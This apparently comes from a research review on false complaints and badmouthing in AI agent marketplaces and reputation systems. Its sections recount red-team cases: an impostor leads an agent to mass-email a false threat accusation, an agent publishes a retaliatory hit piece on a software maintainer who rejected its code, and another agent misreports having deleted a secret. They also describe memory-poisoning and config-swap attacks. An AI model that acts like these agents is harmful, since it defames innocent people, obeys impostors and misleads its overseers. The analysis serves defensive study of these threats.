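Few of the systems considered so far limit the damage from false complaints relative to their cost. But the attack can cost B less than it pays out. The formula doesn't subtract refunds, so if a seller refunds B in the hope of better feedback, the slander becomes cheaper. B could also pay a second account of its own through a chain that includes A, if A trusts that account. B would get the money back, and the negative feedback would still destroy other agents' trust in A.

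B can harm A without complaining. If B pays through links that A depends on and gives no feedback, the trust stays locked until the deadline, and B can then lock it again. Zhang and colleagues discuss this tactic but leave a full solution to later work.

AgentValve is also too expensive for small jobs. In tests of a prototype, approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21 at Ethereum's prices, while the median x402 payment was one cent. In a network built from real Ethereum transactions, 44% of the sampled payments were impossible because the network had too little trust to support them. In larger artificial networks, nearly all payments went through if the rules allowed long enough chains.

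### An impostor and a false emergency

Agents can also damage reputations outside any rating system, by email or in public posts. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes experiments from February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts and shared chat channels with people and other agents. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to long-term memory, software tools and messaging services.

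In the eleventh case, Shapira pretended to be the owner of Ash, an agent that used the model Kimi K2.5. She falsely told Ash that someone called "Haman Harasha", the name of the villain in the biblical Book of Esther, was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. She asked Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about the threat on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

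Ash sent the accusation to its full mailing list and to others outside it. It also tried to post on Moltbook but failed because its account was already suspended. Within minutes, several people who had received the email asked Shapira about it.

A person made the accusation and decided to spread it. Ash supplied its address book, and the recipients already knew it as a sender. A competitor could use the same method to make false complaints appear to come from an independent agent, without opening any Sybil accounts. This would also get around defences that judge raters by their past reports, because the agent might have an excellent record.

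The experiment shows that such an attack can work, but not how often. The agents resisted some similar attempts. One refused when another researcher asked it to post a fake system alert containing hidden instructions for other agents. The set-up was also less secure than OpenClaw's developers recommend, since they advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. The email prompted questions, but the researchers don't report that anyone acted on the accusation.

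The idea for this test came from a case in which one agent warned another without anyone telling it to. Shapira had asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of what they had been doing. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Shapira was trying to find out how their systems were organised. Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests from Shapira.

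Doug's warning was reasonable, since Shapira was testing the agents' defences. But Mira accepted Doug's interpretation after a short conversation, and a false warning might have had the same effect. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it is unclear whether the warning would have affected later decisions.

### The attack on a software maintainer

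The same month, an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports that an account called crabby-rathbun had submitted a small change meant to make the program faster. The change was clearly AI-generated, and the account appeared to run on OpenClaw. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the task was open only to human contributors.

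The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), Shambaugh describes the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

Like a selective report, the post started from a real event, Shambaugh's rejection of the code. But it unfairly attributed the rejection to personal prejudice, when a project rule accounted for it.

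Shambaugh initially said the agent was autonomous and its owner unknown. The operator later came forward. According to the blogger Jonas, the operator denied ordering the attack and claimed to have given the agent a "soul" and let it run. "Soul" probably refers to SOUL.md, one of the files where OpenClaw stores an agent's character and instructions.

If the operator's account is true, this is the closest known example of an agent badmouthing someone without instructions to do so. But the operator had an obvious reason to deny responsibility, and Jonas's summary is second-hand. The agent's general instructions could also have encouraged it to fight back, even if nobody told it to attack Shambaugh. The incident is therefore good evidence that an AI agent can publish a personal attack, but weaker evidence that the agent decided to do so on its own.

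Free text on the open web is harder to correct than a rating. Jonas points out that the post cost the operator almost nothing and that Shambaugh's future employers could find it through a search engine. No marketplace could give it less weight or lower the agent's standing as a rater.

However, the attack may have done less harm than intended. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* presents Shambaugh as someone to learn from, but also says that he lost much of his privacy by coming forward. Some of the media coverage also contained false reports, in the form of quotations from him that an AI had made up, though probably without any intention to harm him.

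### Attacks on rival agents

The targets in both incidents were people, one of them fictional, and neither was a competitor. Shambaugh was closer to a customer who had declined an offer, so the agent's response was more like an eBay seller's retaliation than a hotel owner's false review of a competing hotel. None of these studies and accounts documents an AI agent badmouthing a rival agent to take its business.

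That is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Up to May 2026, most agents in the ERC-8004 registries offered no service with which to compete, and those that did usually earned very little. The motive to attack rivals should grow as the market does. Zhang and colleagues report that the number of agents registered in blockchain markets had passed 550,000 by October.

A false complaint about an agent's work would also be hard to recognise in the existing records. Researchers could often use the blockchain to check whether a competing agent's owner funded the accounts that gave the low ratings, and whether payments then moved to that competitor. They would still have to find out whether the work was good, and the agents do that work off the blockchain.

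## How AI agents differ from people as sources and targets of false reports

Even a complete and honest record of an agent's work helps a buyer only if the agent still behaves as it did when it earned the record. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that language-model agents don't meet this condition, so reputation is the wrong tool for governing them. They focus mainly on agents that misbehave and escape the consequences, and they say little about false reports. But their argument is also relevant to badmouthing, because it applies to the agents that write reports as well as those the reports are about.

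### Why reputation may not fit language-model agents

Reputation informs strangers about a party's past conduct, and it also punishes or rewards that party, which gives it a reason to behave well. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for this to work:

- the party keeps the same identity over time;
- its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour;
- it deals with others repeatedly;
- it and the community remember what happened;
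- others can observe its behaviour or get reliable reports of it;
- it experiences a bad reputation as a cost;
- a new identity is expensive;
- others learn from seeing it punished.

People roughly meet these conditions because each has a single body, which others recognise and which feels the pain of exclusion. An agent consists of a model, a prompt, a memory store and some tools, and its operator can replace any of them without changing the agent's name. If the owner of translation agent A switches to a cheaper model, A's beta score stays at 0.885, even though nobody has rated the new combination.

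Hu and colleagues call this "config-swap laundering". They also describe "fork laundering", in which someone copies a trusted agent, alters the copy and profits from its resemblance to the original. A new prompt can also give the same model a different character. In one study they cite, assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Punishment doesn't change the model either, because its weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while it works. Punishment can affect the agent only through an external memory, which the operator can erase.

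Hu and colleagues compare such agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, who have two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. Courts have struggled for over a century to decide who is responsible for what such a person does. Hu and colleagues argue that responsibility is harder still to assign for agents, because an agent's versions don't share a body.

Some researchers would rather constrain agents in advance. Cryptography would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, software would monitor its actions, and the system would stop it automatically if it departed from its declared behaviour. Any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory would reset its reputation.

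Resetting an agent's reputation whenever its prompt changes would make badmouthing easier, because a false complaint does far more harm to a newcomer than to an agent with a long record. An agent whose owner improved its prompt every week would always be close to a newcomer.

### Objections and replies

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that companies have useful reputations without having bodies. They reply that a company's reputation works because its shareholders, managers and employees suffer when that reputation falls. Another objection is that marketplace reviews work for products, and they reply that products are materially stable and their manufacturers are liable for defects.

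Even if better training makes future models behave more steadily, an operator could still swap or copy the agent. Models that keep learning might remember being punished, but their behaviour would also keep changing. People's characters change too, but nobody can copy a person or restore an earlier version of them.

If a company's reputation works because the people behind it lose money when it falls, an agent's reputation can work for the same reason. A restaurant can replace its chef overnight and keep its rating, which will mislead some diners, but the owner still loses customers if the food gets worse. Frequent hidden changes make a score less informative but not useless.

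Hu and colleagues also go further than the proof they cite when they conclude that no reputation function for agents can be Sybil-proof. The proof covers only symmetric functions, so it does not apply to scores that start from a trusted agent.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues partly tests whether agents respond to sanctions. The note that made their AI merchants more honest worked because it mentioned lost reputation and sales; a generic note at the same moments made no difference. But the merchants went back to inventing product features when their ratings recovered. When the software kept the lesson in memory, the share of added features that were invented stayed near 20% for Llama 3.3 and 16% for Gemma 3, roughly 60 percentage points lower than when lying had no penalty. For the other two models, the share fell by 17 and 34 points.

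Hu and colleagues are right that a model by itself doesn't learn from a bad score, but a model with a suitable memory can. The operator could erase that memory, but an operator that wants sales has a reason to keep it.

### Can the operator answer for the agent?

The strongest objection is that an agent has a lasting operator who collects the money and can be sanctioned. Hu and colleagues accept this for today's commercial services, but expect it to stop being true as agents delegate to other agents. The person nominally in charge may then take the blame for actions they barely understood. Eventually, some agents may have no owner, such as abandoned programs that keep running or agents that pay for their own computing.

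The law has begun to hold operators responsible. California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The statute doesn't settle how to divide responsibility, so Yao proposes using interaction logs to find where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. The attack on Scott Shambaugh is one of Yao's test cases, because the operator had reportedly given the agent broad freedom to blog and hadn't reviewed the post.

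In another case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, but eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. An operator can thus end up paying for something he never ordered.

The victim of an AI agent's false report must first find out who operates the agent. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain that the victim can see what the agent did but not whose account it used, while the company hosting the model has the account records but doesn't know which to search. They propose that an authorised investigator give the agent text containing a distinctive code, then ask the company to search its logs from the same few minutes for that code. This worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying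 to hide.

An operator trying to hide could remove the code, so Chocron and colleagues then use features the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. A slanderer could still avoid being traced by running a model on their own computers, which the method doesn't cover. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers are equally hard to trace. Investigators can already solve individual cases, but too slowly to keep up with large numbers of agents.

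In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare the identity checks banks run on customers with linking an AI's acts to a person. According to Hu and colleagues, the paper also proposes a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AIs, that could hold property and be sued. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes combining a cryptographic identity, fingerprints of the agent's software and behaviour, and a record of who is liable for the agent.

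The operator objection holds for most agents that sell services. Their owners need to receive payments and want customers to return, so a bad reputation hurts their business. The objection is weaker for raters, because an account that only files complaints can operate without income or customers. The rival that profits from the complaints has both, but its reputation will suffer only if someone proves that it is connected to the account.

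### Raters that are disposable, copied or deceived

An operator can retire an AI rater after one lie and start another copy. The operator can also take an agent whose account has a long record of accurate ratings and change its prompt so that it lies about one rival. A defence that checks the rater's past accuracy would then rely on ratings made under a different prompt.

A slanderer might be able to spread a false report through an honest rater. Hu and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA, which planted false memories in agents 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries. A rival might use such an attack to make the bank's agent remember a failed translation by A. The bank's agent would then report the failure in good faith, and its excellent record as a rater would make the report more convincing. This is an inference, since MINJA was not an attack on a reputation system.

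Honest agents can also give undeserved bad reports without any attacker. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, marked other models' answers using one model's answers as the key. The marking model underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. It overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company.

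A client's agent that checks A's translation against its own could make the same mistake, so the best translators might receive the most undeserved complaints. If 100 clients used the same model as judge, the beta score would count one shared error as 100 independent reports.

Agents may lack some human motives for false reports. In *Bonik Somiti* (2026), a survey of online sellers in Bangladesh, 36 reported that buyers had manipulated their reputations, often out of anger or personal grudges. One buyer and his friends responded to a misunderstanding with mass reports and fake reviews. There is no good evidence that an agent can hold a grudge, but the post about Shambaugh read like retaliation, and whether a real grudge lies behind such a post may not matter much to its target.

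### Targets that can change their names

A slandered agent can take a new name and keep all its skills, but it loses the record it has earned.

An operator could spread the risk by working under several names at once, but each name would have a shorter record. If A's 50 reports were divided equally among five names, each would have 9 good reports and 1 bad one, for a score of 10/12 = 0.833. One false complaint would lower the affected name's score to 10/13 = 0.769, a loss of 0.064, compared with 0.017 for the single long record. The other four names would be unharmed.

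The operator bears the financial loss. In Yang and colleagues' market, some satisfied buyers complained by mistake. Honest sellers kept 96% of their sales when the platform used a beta score, 91% under a harsh fixed penalty, and 100% under the researchers' rule, which forgives a normal level of complaints.

An agent might also believe a false complaint about itself. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which agents were falsely told that something was wrong with their verifiably correct work. Some accepted the accusation and damaged the work, sometimes even after recognising the evidence in their favour. A translation agent that revises its methods in response to reviews could therefore get worse because of a false one, giving later clients real reasons to complain.

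### Buyers that believe the same story

People who hear a rumour differ in how readily they believe it. AI buyers may differ less, since most of the agents in a 2025 index that Hu and colleagues cite relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Using models from different companies gives limited protection, because different models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors.

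*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6, and found that they gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. This excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most in structure.

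If ten buyers' agents each have a 20% chance of believing a false complaint about A, two will believe it on average, whether or not their errors are related. The chance that all ten believe it is about one in ten million if they judge independently, but if they always judge alike, it is one in five, and A could lose every customer at once. A rival can also improve those odds by testing different complaints on its own copy of the buyers' model until one works, which it couldn't do with a person.

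Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation shows how similar judgements can exclude someone. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the choices had been independent and random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference.

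These studies measure shared mistakes rather than whether models believe slander. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its tests, a line such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced every model's accuracy at choosing products by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. The line was praise, but a false complaint might affect just as many models.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), however, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of six manipulation strategies that businesses put in their descriptions, while GPT-4o and some smaller models were vulnerable to several. A false story might therefore fool buyers that use one model but not others.

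Buyers that consult each other may not correct the error. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents that each saw part of the evidence had to work out a fact together. One deceptive agent lowered the share of the other agents' votes that went to the truth by about 51 percentage points, and most of the drop appeared as soon as the agents began exchanging testimony.

Agents can also mistake agreement for confirmation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues describe how a researcher posing as the owner of two agents, Doug and Mira, emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, and each took the other's agreement as extra assurance. They were right, but both had relied on confirmation from the account that had supposedly been stolen.

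*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how a fabricated claim can pass from agents' messages into their private memories and into articles that other agents find by searching. Deleting the original complaint would not remove these copies, so a correction may have to reach many places.

### What receipts and logs can check

Agents have a large advantage over human victims of rumour because their dealings can leave detailed records. Suppose A and the law firm's agent both sign a receipt with the deadline, the delivery time and a digital fingerprint of the translated file, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. A can then disprove a claim that it never delivered the work or delivered it late. If the law firm's converter garbled a clause, A can produce the file it delivered, show that it matches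 the fingerprint and ask another translator to read it.

In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose attaching such evidence to each assessment, along with the method of checking and its strength. Expert review that actively looks for faults would count for more than an automated test. Agents would also post a deposit that they could lose for poor work. A marketplace could ask raters for a deposit too, though this would have the same drawback as an entry fee. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents might collude with the people or programs checking their work to get bad work approved, and they suggest assigning checkers at random. This would also help against slander, because a rival could pay a checker to confirm a false complaint.

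A signature shows who made a record, not whether it is true. Ash, one of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, reported that it had deleted a secret that was still recoverable. Signing that report would have preserved the error. Chishti and colleagues add that whoever runs a log can selectively delete signed entries, and they propose anchoring the records to a blockchain to prevent this. That protects existing entries, but events that nobody recorded would still be missing from the log.

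Receipts protect least against selective reports. A receipt would confirm the law firm's complaint about its one late translation. Payment records would at least show the firm's 39 other jobs, and a marketplace could count its silence about them as positive feedback.

But that rule would also reward bad sellers whose customers don't complain. In the earlier example based on eBay, it would give a seller with 21 dissatisfied buyers out of 100 a score of 100/102 = 0.980, because only one of the 21 complained.

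A better rule might be for the marketplace to choose which jobs a client must rate. If it picked five of the law firm's 40 jobs at random, the late job would be among them one time in eight. The client could still lie, but it could no longer choose which jobs to report. Even then, a truthful written review could mislead by dwelling on one clumsy sentence in an otherwise excellent translation.

### Rumours, ratings and written reports compared

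The table labels an entry "evidence" if it rests on experiments, field data or documented cases, and "inference" if it extends such findings to a new setting or rests on reasoning alone.

| | Human rumour | Numerical rating attacks | Free-text reports by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Evidence: anger, loyalty, enjoyment or gain | Evidence from human markets: rivalry and retaliation | Inference: an operator's instructions, or a goal that a false report would serve |
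| Cost | Inference: little money, but a risk to friendships | Evidence: about a quarter of a cent on one blockchain, or the price of a room on Expedia | Inference: very little, unless the platform requires a purchase |
| Speed | Inference: hours or days, as people talk | Evidence: one group of accounts filed 6,295 ratings in a day | Evidence: Ash's false accusation drew questions within minutes |
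| Checkability | Inference: low, because rumours rarely leave a record | Evidence: a site can confirm a purchase, but not that the rating is fair | Inference: receipts can test specific claims, but not reveal everything a report omits |
| Punishment | Evidence: liars who seem honest can escape it | Evidence from simulations: defences fail when most raters lie and use new accounts daily | Inference: effective only if someone can trace the operator |
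| Harm to the target | Evidence: lower earnings in experiments; distress among excluded adolescents, though the cause is uncertain | Evidence from a mock shop: a loss of 0.1 stars cuts sales to AI buyers by over a third | Inference: many customers lost at once if their agents use similar models |
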